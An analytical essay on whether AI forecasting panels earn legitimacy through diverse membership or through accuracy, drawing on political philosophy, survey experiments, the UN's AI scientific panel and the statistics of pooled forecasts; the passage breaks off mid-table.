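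The simplest argument that large numbers of people produce good results is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,000 people each have a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority has about a 73% chance of being right, though Estlund says it is almost certain to be. With 10,000 people, the chance is about 98%. Estlund rejects the theorem as a basis for authority because people with a shared prejudice can easily do worse than chance, which is the same problem as shared error on a forecasting panel.

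Estlund's jury is a useful comparison for the official who uses a panel. An official who consults a competent panel, which the government chose by an open and fair procedure, has a good defence against the charge of recklessness if the forecast turns out to be wrong. The comparison doesn't work for belief, because a trial has to end in a verdict that everybody follows, but nobody has to believe a forecast, and a citizen with better evidence should go on disagreeing with it. Estlund accepts the same limit for democracy, where he thinks a fair procedure gives people moral reasons to obey a law but no special reason to think it correct.

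Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains, puts more weight on results. Raz thinks an authority is legitimate if following it, rather than their own judgment, helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. Its directives should then replace their own reasons, not add to them. If an official's estimate is 60% and the panel's is 20%, treating the panel as an authority in this sense means using 20%, not averaging the two to get 40%. For forecasts, Raz's test is close to a test of whether the panel is more accurate than the official.

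A sensible standard for forecasting panels combines the two views. A panel must at least forecast better than chance, because fairness cannot make up for failing to do so. A stricter minimum would be to beat a simple rule that extends the existing trend, which the combined forecast in the 2022 tournament failed to do. Among panels that meet the minimum, a government could reasonably choose a slightly less accurate one if that panel's selection and reasoning were easier to defend in public.

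### A machine that nobody accepts

Suppose a machine forecasts better than every human panel on thousands of questions, but no legislature will listen to it. It has no perceived legitimacy, and no practical value because nobody uses it. It would still deserve acceptance by Raz's test, since officials who followed it would make better decisions. This case is less far-fetched now that machines have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

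A legislator who rejects a machine's forecast of next year's electricity demand just because a machine made it is probably making a mistake. A long public record on similar questions is itself a reason to trust the forecast, and people with very different politics can check that record. Rejecting a machine's forecast of extinction is more reasonable, because nobody can say how far a record on short-term questions applies to extinction, and a number without an explanation is just as hard to defend when it comes from a computer.

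People may also want somebody to answer for the decision. At a discussion that Harvard Kennedy School reported, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wanted to use predictive tools up to the point of decision, with human judgment and responsibility from there. A minister can use the machine's forecast and take responsibility for acting on it. This requires only relying on the machine, not trusting it. Jones thinks reliance is the proper attitude to machinery, although she allows that people could trust an artificial agent. The machine therefore doesn't have to be part of a diverse panel to be acceptable, but somebody has to be accountable for using it.

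### A popular panel that scores badly

Suppose a panel has members from every region and political camp, publishes its rules and is widely liked. Its average Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to every question. The panel has perceived legitimacy but doesn't deserve it as a source of forecasts. By Estlund's standard it does worse than a coin, and by O'Neill's the public has misplaced its trust. In practice it is probably worse than the machine that nobody accepts, because people act on the panel's mistakes.

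Whether such a panel misleads the public depends on what people think they are accepting. If its organisers present the membership as evidence that the forecasts are accurate, the panel is misleading. If they publish the scores prominently and people like the panel anyway, the organisers have deceived no one, though an official who relies on it is careless. The difficult case is a panel whose organisers never claim that diversity makes it accurate but know that readers will assume so. Since people often judge credibility by who took part, saying nothing about the scores can leave readers with a false belief that the organisers could easily have corrected.

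Organisers could also win acceptance by changing the forecast. Government representatives from 195 countries approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. If the critics are right, the approval procedure would be the cause, rather than the diversity of the scientists. A forecasting panel can avoid this by fixing the rule for combining its members' forecasts in advance and letting nobody negotiate over the result.

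Even an inaccurate panel can be useful to the public if it represents a range of opinion well and describes its results honestly. It can report what people from different countries and camps expect and where they disagree, which a government may need to know before it negotiates with them. Readers can most easily tell whether a panel is accurate as well as representative when many of its questions have resolved and the organisers publish the scores. For a forecast about 2050, they may have little to judge it by except the list of members.

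## Whether people trust diverse panels more

Researchers have tested whether the membership of city councils, expert panels and juries of social media users affects how willing people are to accept them, but apparently no one has tested this for an AI forecasting panel. We therefore have to draw any conclusions about forecasting panels from studies of these other bodies, most of which make decisions rather than predictions.

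In the nearest study on AI, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the forecast rather than who made it. They gave 2,440 US adults different dates for the arrival of "transformative AI", from 2026 to 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs, but hardly changed when they expected job losses to happen or whether they supported retraining programmes or a universal basic income. If moving the date by more than thirty years changes so little, changing who sits on the panel may not change the public's policy views much either. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked Americans what kinds of organisation they would trust to oversee powerful AI, which is a different job from forecasting it.

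### Gender balance on elected bodies

For *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018) had a representative sample of Americans read a made-up newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee. Depending on the version, the committee was either all male or gender-balanced, and it either raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment.

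Both men and women thought the process was fairer, and trusted the institution more, when the committee was gender-balanced, whatever it decided. Balance improved their opinion of the decision itself only when the committee lowered the penalties. According to the abstract of the full article, *All Male Panels?*, women's equal presence legitimises decisions that go against women's interests, which is a reason to doubt that acceptance is good in itself.

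A separate group read about penalties for mistreating farm animals. They too thought the balanced committee's process was fairer, but the committee's membership didn't affect their view of the decision itself. This result is more useful for forecasting because most questions about AI progress also have little to do with gender. Readers might well consider a balanced forecasting panel fairer without finding its forecast more believable.

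Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo later ran a larger version of their study in twelve democracies, including Mexico, Norway and the United States (*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, 2025). They surveyed over 17,000 people, who read about a city council that required training for certain employees. The analysis kept 13,274 respondents after excluding those who rushed or misremembered the council's decision. When the training was about sexual harassment, people rated the decision 0.30 standard deviations higher if it came from four men and four women than if it came from eight men. They rated the process 0.85 standard deviations higher, roughly the difference between the median and the 80th percentile.

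The second figure is very large for a survey experiment, probably in part because of the wording. One of the three questions about the process began "Thinking for a moment about the gender composition of the council". The researchers reasonably wanted people's explicit views on the subject, but someone who reads a forecast in a newspaper gets no such prompt. The 0.30 is probably a better guide to what an ordinary reader would feel, though it too comes from a topic where gender obviously matters.

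People may trust a diverse panel less if they learn that its members were chosen under a quota. Respondents who read that the parties had to run equal numbers of male and female candidates rated the balanced council 0.08 standard deviations lower on the decision and 0.11 lower on the process, but still far above the all-male council. The drop was smaller in countries with more demanding quotas. I expect it would be somewhat larger for a panel of experts, since people suppose that experts get their seats on merit, but the study covers only elected councils.

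### Mixed panels of experts

Chow and Han (2022), in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, studied a group closer to a forecasting panel. They told 2,557 US adults about eight experts the UN refugee agency had sent to investigate the treatment of refugees on the US–Mexican border. Each respondent saw photographs of one of four panels, then read a report that either criticised the United States or found nothing wrong. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

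| Panel | The process was fair | The panel can be trusted | Right decision for refugees | Right decision for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All white, all male | 38.9 | 42.5 | 54.7 | 52.0 |
| Mixed race, all male | 41.9 | 49.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| All white, mixed gender | 41.5 | 45.8 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Mixed race, mixed gender | 52.4 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 |

The panel that mixed both race and gender scored about 13.5 points higher on fairness and 12 points higher on trust than the panel of white men. Panels with only one kind of diversity scored slightly higher. Chow and Han conclude that people need to see both kinds. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with only about 640 respondents per panel, a gap of less than about five points could easily be chance. One kind of diversity may have a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

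The panel's conclusion also affected people's judgments. Of those who read the critical report, 64.4% thought the panel had made the right decision for refugees, compared with 46.6% of those who read the favourable one. That 18-point gap is more than three times the gap between the most and least diverse panels. For fairness, the gap between the panels was larger, at 13.5 points compared with 5 between the reports. Much as in the farm-animal experiment, people judged the process largely by who took part and the decision largely by what the panel concluded.

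Diversity raised agreement with the conclusion only for the favourable report, which was the less popular of the two. For that report, the mixed panel raised agreement that the decision was right for Americans by 13 points and that it was right for refugees by 8. An AI panel might therefore benefit most from diverse membership when its forecast is unwelcome, which is also when it matters most that people believe it. But Chow and Han chose refugee policy because race is prominent in it, and they don't claim that the effect would extend to subjects such as military security. Forecasts of benchmark scores or electricity use are probably closer to military security than to refugee policy in this respect.

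### Experts against representative juries

Adding people from outside the field can make a panel more representative but less expert. Research on who should decide whether social media posts are misleading gives some idea of how the public weighs representativeness against expertise. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 3,000 Americans to rate juries that differed in membership, size, qualifications and whether the jurors talked to each other. The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with the jury's decision, which is a sensible test because almost anyone will accept a jury that agrees with them.

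These ratings are for the most basic version of each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each jury had three members, who did not discuss the posts.

| Who decides | Legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Laypeople, nationally representative | 3.4 |
| Users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
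| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

People rated politically balanced juries nearly half a point more legitimate than juries drawn from the platform's users, which is decent support for the legitimacy argument. Expertise raised ratings slightly more. Lay juries matched the experts' ratings only when they had 30 members, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the posts. A jury of 3,000 was rated no higher than one of 30, so people may not trust LEAP's sample of 1,400 members of the public any more than they would trust a few dozen.

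Ratings also varied by political party. Republicans and Democrats both ranked subject experts first among the basic juries, but Republicans rated them lower than Democrats did. When the juries had every improvement, Republicans preferred the lay juries to the best expert ones, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally.

Martel and colleagues didn't compare a politically balanced panel of experts with an unbalanced one. Organisers of AI forecasting panels need that comparison most, because they usually choose among experts. The results are better evidence against replacing experts with laypeople than for or against diversifying the experts.

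*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), a smaller study of 100 Facebook users, also found that people preferred experts. The researchers had expected juries of ordinary users to win because juries are more democratic. But 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that the platform would not vet them strictly enough. One objected that the jurors "could be just about anybody". According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, participants considered algorithms the most impartial of the processes but still less legitimate than expert panels. People could resist an accurate machine forecaster in the same way, even if they believe it is unbiased.

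### Employers, disciplines and parties

People looking at a list of experts may care more about where the members work than about their sex or nationality. In *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, Drummond, Gray and colleagues (2020) asked 900 US adults about the board that gives scientific advice to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They randomly told participants that 80%, 50% or 20% of the board's scientists came from industry and the rest from universities. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the board to make unbiased recommendations.

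After adjusting for values and demographics, the average participant trusted the mostly academic board 0.44 points more than the mostly industrial one. The estimated gap depended heavily on politics. It was about 0.9 points for someone two steps more liberal than average on a seven-step scale, and about zero for someone two steps more conservative. The evenly split board scored about 0.3 points higher than the mostly industrial one among both liberals and conservatives. This seems to favour mixed boards, since no other option gained equally across the political spectrum. However, the gain was not statistically significant without the adjustments, and the average participant still trusted the academic board most.

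An AI panel that recruits from AI companies could have the same problem. Company staff may know things about upcoming models that outsiders don't, but some readers will trust the panel less for including them.

In *Public perception of scientists*, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) showed 1,005 US adults pairs of imaginary scientists, varying several traits at once, and asked which one they would choose to advise their local government. Participants were 16 to 31 percentage points more likely to choose a physicist, medical scientist or environmental scientist than an economist, and 9 points more likely to choose someone from a university than someone from government. Race and sex made very little difference on average, but Democrats were 8 points more likely to choose a woman than a man, while Republicans were 6 points less likely.

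An organiser who adds economists to make a panel look broader may be adding the people the public trusts least. Economists could still be worth including for the accuracy of their employment forecasts, but that is a separate reason from public trust.

Half the participants also saw each scientist's political party. Republicans favoured only Republicans, while Democrats liked Democrats and independents about equally. Sonmez and colleagues tested individual advisers, so we can't tell how people would react to a panel with both parties on it. Each side might be reassured to see its own members there, or put off by the other party's. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025; 7,800 participants) found that liberals generally trust scientists more than conservatives do, and that the size of the difference depends on the scientist's occupation. A single figure for "public trust"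 in a panel can hide these differences between political groups and between occupations.

### Whether anybody uses the advice more

Good survey ratings are not enough to make the practical case for legitimacy, because officials also have to use the forecasts. There seems to be no experiment on whether policymakers use forecasts more when a diverse panel makes them. The evidence is therefore limited to the case studies of scientific advice, which rarely isolate a single cause.

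Medicine provides the closest evidence on professionals. Black Americans are 13% of the US population but less than 5% of clinical trial participants, according to *Heidi Williams*, a summary of the research named after one of the economists behind it. The abstract of *Representation and Extrapolation* (Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians who care for Black patients were more willing to prescribe a drug if researchers had tested it on a representative sample. The effect was large enough to close the existing gap in how often doctors prescribe new medicines. The paper also found that Black patients changed their beliefs about a drug more when the trial was more representative.

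These results are impressive, but they concern the patients in a trial, and the studies did not vary who the scientists were. A drug can work differently in different groups of people, so it makes sense to ask whether a trial included anyone like you. That reason does not apply to a forecasting panel, because its members are not a sample of what it forecasts.

The comparison works better for questions about particular places. If a panel forecasts how quickly Kenyan hospitals will adopt AI, and nobody on it has worked in Kenya, a Kenyan health official has good reason to discount the answer. The economists' model also predicts diminishing returns to representation, which suggests that the first member or two from a missing group would matter most.

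### Trust that rests on a mistake

People may trust diverse panels more because they think diverse panels are more accurate. Most participants in *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds* mistakenly expected diverse crowds to be more accurate. The samples were small, with 201 people recruited online for the questions on politics and sport, and 64 people at a festival for the one about a concert. About a quarter thought a single-party crowd would do better on politics, but only about 6% thought a single-sex crowd would do better on the concert question.

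Suppose a citizen accepts a panel's forecast because half the panel's members are women, and she assumes this makes the forecast more accurate. Part of her trust then rests on a false belief, so by O'Neill's standard it is badly placed, even if the panel happens to be good. The organisers can't take much credit for such trust, and they may lose it once the forecasts are scored.

But it's hard to say how much of the trust is like this, because the study didn't ask people how much they trusted each crowd. Results from the other experiments are mixed. In the farm-animal study, people thought the balanced committee was fairer but didn't think its decision was any better, so a belief in better judgment can't explain much of its perceived fairness. In Chow and Han's study, the most diverse panel also persuaded more people that its conclusion was right. That may be because people expected a mixed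 panel to be more accurate, or because they expected it to care more about refugees.

An experimenter could separate these motives by describing two forecasting panels with identical past Brier scores, one more diverse than the other. If people still preferred the diverse panel, they would be valuing something other than accuracy, such as fairness, and their preference would not be a mistake. The false belief is also only about social diversity. There is better evidence for trusting a panel because its members think in different ways, since crowds that mixed intuitive and analytical judgments were more accurate.

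### How the UN chose its AI panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an example of an organisation that takes diversity of membership very seriously. It is not a forecasting panel, and the forward-looking statements in its first report are often too loose to score. According to one passage, the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and if this continues, agents will "soon" manage tasks that take programmers days or weeks. "Soon" is too vague for anyone to calculate a Brier score for this prediction.

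According to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel, an open call in autumn 2025 attracted over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries for 40 places. The UN selected members for expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of gender and geography, including both developing and developed countries. It also considered nominations from governments, and no more than two members could share a nationality. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regions.

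The 40 members listed in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. Three members are from the United States or Canada, and eight are from Africa. LEAP's weighting targets, by contrast, put 60% of its experts in North America. LEAP goes by where people live and the UN by nationality, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the UN was obviously trying to satisfy a different audience, since it wanted a panel that nearly every government could recognise as partly its own.

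### The vote of February 2026

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

The United States objected mainly to the UN having such a panel at all. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) quotes the US representative calling the panel and a related forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that she refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent" way. The panel already had two American professors,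 the most any country could have, and no change in membership would have resolved the objection to the UN's mandate.

Ukraine supported the panel's creation and had joined a European statement welcoming it, but it had "serious reservations" about one nominee, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Ukraine's representative said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Replacing him might have won Ukraine's vote, but it could also have lost the vote of Russia, which voted in favour.

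Supporters also had different priorities. Mexico praised the balance of disciplines and regions. China and Iran wanted the panel to consider developing countries' needs. The European Union called excellence and independence essential to the panel's legitimacy, and the United Kingdom asked the members to publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

The vote shows that a panel with a very broad membership can still be rejected outright by the country that leads the world in AI. The 117 votes don't measure how much diversity helps, because governments vote with their allies and against their rivals, and they voted before the panel had written anything. A narrower panel might still have lost many more votes. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, said that the bloc had consistently called for their fair inclusion in AI governance, and those countries might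 not have backed a panel that left them out.

### The preliminary report and the panel's independence

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights. The panel warns that safeguards are not keeping up with the technology. When it announced the report, the United Nations (2026) stressed that the members were independent of any government, company or institution.

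A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust. They point out that the report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it contains no declarations of individual members' interests. They say that none of this is evidence of capture.

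The UN requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. But disclosures that outsiders can't read don't help them decide whether Ukraine was right about the Russian member, or whether to worry about the members who work for large technology companies. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the disclosures, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside.

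They also ask whether governments can filter what the panel publishes, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. The UN has a better answer to this than they acknowledge. It says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and according to the report, the members had full discretion over its content. However, the report's release was timed to suit a meeting of governments.

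The report gives more space to the most advanced AI systems and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. In their most interesting criticism, Tucker and colleagues say that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without an account of how the panel set its priorities, readers can't tell whether they reflect a considered judgment or just who was on the panel. Balancing regions and genders doesn't stop members' interests from shaping the priorities, because experts from 37 countries can share research interests, and a few famous members can have more influence than the rest.

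This is one opinion article, so it can't show how the panel is regarded in general. It isn't hostile to the idea of the panel, and Dignum, who co-wrote it, sat on the UN body that first recommended the panel. Still, nearly all its recommendations are about methods, funding and conflicts of interest, and the only one that touches on membership is to pay attention to balance in the author teams. This suggests that once the panel was diverse, Dignum and her co-authors turned to other concerns, such as who pays for it.

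Independence may well matter more to people than diversity, but few experiments vary both. Sonmez and colleagues' study comes closest, and in it a scientist's employer made much more difference than race or sex. *Citizens perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* reports an experiment on the European Food Safety Authority in which expertise made the agency more legitimate to Dutch citizens and a bad reputation made it less so. *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (2026) argues that agencies in politicised settings can protect their legitimacy by citing their competence to justify resisting pressure.

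None of these experiments tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosing that several members work for AI companies could easily make readers trust a panel less, but if the conflict is real, the panel is better off without that misplaced trust. Forecasting panels have an advantage because readers can compare industry members' forecasts with everyone else's. LEAP's industry experts rarely disagreed with its other professions, which is more reassuring than a promise that everyone serves in a personal capacity.

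## When new members widen the spread of forecasts

A panel that recruits people with unusual views of AI usually reports a wider spread of forecasts afterwards. Critics can then complain that the panel is indecisive, and supporters can reply that it has become more honest. The width alone is not evidence about accuracy, because it depends only on the members' answers, and accuracy also depends on what happens.

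### When a newcomer raises the variance

Suppose the forecasts of *n* members have a variance of *s*², and a newcomer's forecast lies at a distance *d* from their mean. The newcomer moves the mean by *d*/(*n* + 1), and the new variance is

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × *s*² + (*n*/(*n* + 1)²) × *d*²

The first term is the old variance, slightly reduced because the old members now make up a smaller part of the panel. The second comes from the newcomer's distance. Together they exceed *s*² exactly when

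*d*² > *s*²(*n* + 1)/*n*

In a large panel, this means a new member whose forecast is more than about one standard deviation from the mean widens the spread. For the nine members whose dates for an AI milestone average 2032 with a standard deviation of two years, the threshold is 2.1 years from the mean. A newcomer who says 2031 or 2033 narrows the spread, and one who says 2028 widens it. The tenth member who says 2052, 20 years from the mean, raises the standard deviation from 2 to about 6.3 years.

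This rule does not depend on the year in which the milestone arrives. The standard deviation rises to 6.3 years whether the milestone arrives in 2036, in which case the newcomer has halved the mean's error, or in 2031, in which case the newcomer has tripled it. The newcomer rule for the mean's error is a separate test, so a newcomer who widens the spread can make the mean more or less accurate, and so can one who narrows it. The table shows all four combinations for a milestone that arrives in 2036.

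| Newcomer's answer | New mean | Error of the mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 2032 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2033 | 2032.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 2031 | 2031.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 2052 | 2034 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 2028 | 2031.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Whether a new member widens the spread also depends on how the spread is measured. The middle half of the nine answers runs from 2030 to 2034. When the tenth member says 2052, the standard deviation triples, but the middle half narrows slightly, running from a little after 2030 to 2034. A panel that publishes only the middle half could therefore recruit a few extreme dissenters without readers noticing any change in the spread.

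Whether a new member widens the spread also depends on who is already on the panel. Adding someone who says 2040 to the original nine would raise the standard deviation from 2 to 3.1 years. If the member who says 2052 has already joined, adding the same person would slightly lower the standard deviation, because 2040 is then within the normal range of disagreement.

### Uncertainty within members and disagreement between them

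So far each member has given a single date, but most forecasters are unsure of their own answers. When members give percentiles, as LEAP's do, an analyst can turn each member's answers into a probability distribution and average those distributions. The average is called the pooled distribution, or linear pool.

A pooled distribution can be wide for two reasons. Members may each be very uncertain, or they may each be fairly sure of different things. The law of total variance separates the two:

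pooled variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means

If each of the nine members has a standard deviation of four years around their own date, the pooled variance is 16 + 4, or 20, and disagreement accounts for a fifth of it. When the tenth member joins with the same personal uncertainty, the pooled variance becomes 16 + 39.6, and disagreement accounts for 71% of it. The pool's standard deviation rises from 4.5 years to 7.5 entirely because the membership changed, since nobody on the panel has become less sure of their own answer.

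Murphy and colleagues did this calculation for LEAP. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's percentiles, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a floor and a ceiling (such as percentages) and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. They then mixed the curves using their survey weights. Across all the questions that allowed it, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

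Experts forecast the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of their pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, noticeably wider than the typical expert's own middle half of roughly 9% to 28%. Individual experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other 47%.

The experts roughly agreed about the present but extrapolated from it differently, so their disagreement grew with the forecast horizon. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, when uncertainty within experts made up 65% of the variance, and 22 points for 2030. Measured as the square roots of the two parts of the variance, the experts' typical personal uncertainty rose from 4.6 points to 16, and the standard deviation of their disagreement rose from 3.4 points to 15.

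On some questions, disagreement among the experts accounts for most of the variance in the pooled forecast. One question asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2030 will come from drugs discovered with AI. The middle half of the pooled forecast ran from 2.4% to 15.7%, and disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance. For 2040, the middle half ran from 8.4% to 53.8%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Forecasters didn't describe the outer quarters of their distributions to LEAP, so the fitted curves fill them in, and variance is very sensitive to the tails. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results are less reliable in the tails. The ranges for the middle half are more reliable than the 49–51 split.

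The split still gives a limit on how much recruitment can affect a panel's spread. If the organisers had found experts who all agreed on one central forecast for working hours but were as unsure as the present members, the pooled standard deviation for 2030 would have fallen from 22 points to 16, which is still nearly three-quarters of the original width. LEAP's broad membership can therefore explain at most part of the width of its forecasts.

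### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that even if every member is well calibrated, their pooled distribution won't be, unless they all give the same forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite this result when they caution that a pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

If two well-calibrated forecasters start from even odds on a yes-or-no event, and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 80%, their average forecast is 80%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so someone who had seen both would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. When both forecasters say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. The average is too close to 50% because it is the same as it would be if both forecasters had seen the same evidence.

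Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities. Their proof uses the percentile at which the outcome lands in each forecast. If a forecaster is calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to land at any percentile. Suppose an outcome lands at the 10th percentile of one member's distribution and the 60th percentile of another's. In an equal pool of the two, it lands at the 35th, because the pool's percentile is always the average of the members'. Averages cluster towards the middle, so outcomes fall near the centre of the pooled distribution more often than they should, which means the distribution is too wide.

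*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that a pool of probability forecasts loses sharpness and can become underconfident as the forecasts become more diverse. This complicates diverse recruitment because the best reason to recruit someone is that they know something the others don't, which is also when a simple pool most understates what the panel knows as a whole.

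Page's identity gives the size of the excess. Let *W* be the average of the members' own variances and let *D*, their disagreement, be the variance of their means. The pool's variance is then *W* + *D*. If the members judge their own uncertainty correctly, their average squared error over many questions will be *W*, and by the identity the squared error of their mean will be *W* − *D*. The pool's variance therefore exceeds the expected squared error of its mean by 2*D*.

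In a simulation from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the pooled forecast of three forecasters is too wide. Their own variances average 3.5. The pool's expected variance is 4.17, but the expected squared error of its mean is only 2.83. The disagreement between the forecasters is 0.67, half the difference between those two figures. Averaging the forecasters' percentiles instead of their probabilities gives a variance of 3.5, which is closer to the squared error but still too high.

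### Overconfident members

If members are overconfident, however, their own ranges are too narrow, and the extra width from disagreement can partly make up for this. *Forecast combinations* credits Stephen Hora with showing this in 2004, both in theory and with data. Gneiting and Ranjan think it helps explain why linear pools have done so well in practice, since the forecasts that people pool are often too narrow.

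LEAP's figures suggest that its experts are in this position. For working hours in 2030, *W* is about 257 squared points and *D* about 227. If the experts had judged their own uncertainty correctly, the expected squared error of their mean would be only about 30. That is a typical error of five or six points for a forecast five years out, compared with the typical expert's own standard deviation of 16. Their mean could be that accurate only if they shared almost no error. This is hard to believe, because they read the same announcements, and the professions' near-identical forecasts on the Millennium Prize Problems suggest that they are often surprised together.

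It is more likely that their stated ranges are too narrow. If the members' true average squared error is *A*, then by the same algebra the mean's squared error is *A* − *D*, which equals the pool's variance when *A* = *W* + 2*D*. For working hours, *A* would have to be 711, a typical error of 27 points against a stated 16. So the pool's width is about right if the errors of LEAP's experts are typically 1.7 times as large as they expect. The pool is too wide if they are less overconfident than that, and too narrow if they are more so. These numbers are uncertain because the tails are, and a single question can't test them.

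### What a newcomer does to the pool's score

Someone who wants a panel's whole distribution, not just its mean, can also use the logarithmic score, which for a quantity is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. In an equally weighted pool of ten, the pool's density is the average of the members' densities, so adding the tenth member improves the score exactly when that member gave the outcome more density than the other nine did on average.

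This favours dissenters. However wrong the tenth member is, the pool keeps nine-tenths of its previous density, so its logarithmic score can fall by at most 0.105. The possible gain has no such limit. In the milestone example, if each member's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, adding the member that forecasts 2052 lowers the score by the full 0.105 when the milestone arrives in 2036. When it arrives in 2045, the score rises by about 0.98, more than nine times as much.

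If the outcome is 2036, adding the new member improves the panel's mean forecast. But that member gave almost no probability to 2036, so adding them also lowers the probability the panel gives to that year. A new member can therefore make a panel's central forecast better and its distribution worse. Before deciding whether the member has helped, an organiser has to know whether readers will use the central forecast or the distribution.

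The limit on the loss holds when one panel member in ten is a newcomer. If half the panel gives the outcome no chance, the score drops by 0.69, which is a large loss to accept for protection against badly wrong forecasts.

### Adding the public to LEAP's FrontierMath forecast

Inclusion and accuracy conflict directly on one LEAP question. In the first wave, the panel forecast the highest score any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath. The question covers Tiers 1 to 3, which range from hard undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist, and excludes the even harder Tier 4. The best score at the time was 19%. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75% among experts and 50% among members of the public.

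Experts with high forecasts pointed out that scores on an older mathematics test had risen from 7% to 90% in three years. Those with low forecasts doubted that language models could show the conceptual creativity that advanced mathematics requires, or thought that the fastest progress was already over.

An organiser who wanted the panel to represent the country might have given experts and the public equal weight in one forecast. For the end of 2025, the question's earliest date, the median expert forecast 31% and the median member of the public 27%. The best score turned out to be 40.7%. If we treat each group's median as its mean, adding the public would have raised the error from 9.7 points to 11.7. It would also have widened the spread of forecasts. If we assume a bell curve and estimate from the middle half of each group's central forecasts, the standard deviation rises from about 7.6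 points to 8.9.

The experts' forecast for 2030 already looks too low. AI passed it in 2026, more than four years early, at least on the current version of the test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports an Epoch AI score of 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 for Anthropic's model. The final figure will probably be higher, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later model reached 98% on Tier 4.

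However, the June 2026 update of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 172 of the original 300 unchanged. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the institute will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. If the old answer key marked correct solutions to all the faulty problems as wrong, a perfect mathematician would score only about 57% on that version. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% shortly before the update, according to AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026).

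The table shows how adding the public would affect the 2030 forecast under both possible outcomes, again with the two groups weighted equally.

| | Central forecast | Standard deviation of members' central forecasts | Error if the score is 87% | Error if the score is 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75% | 22 points | −12 | +18 |
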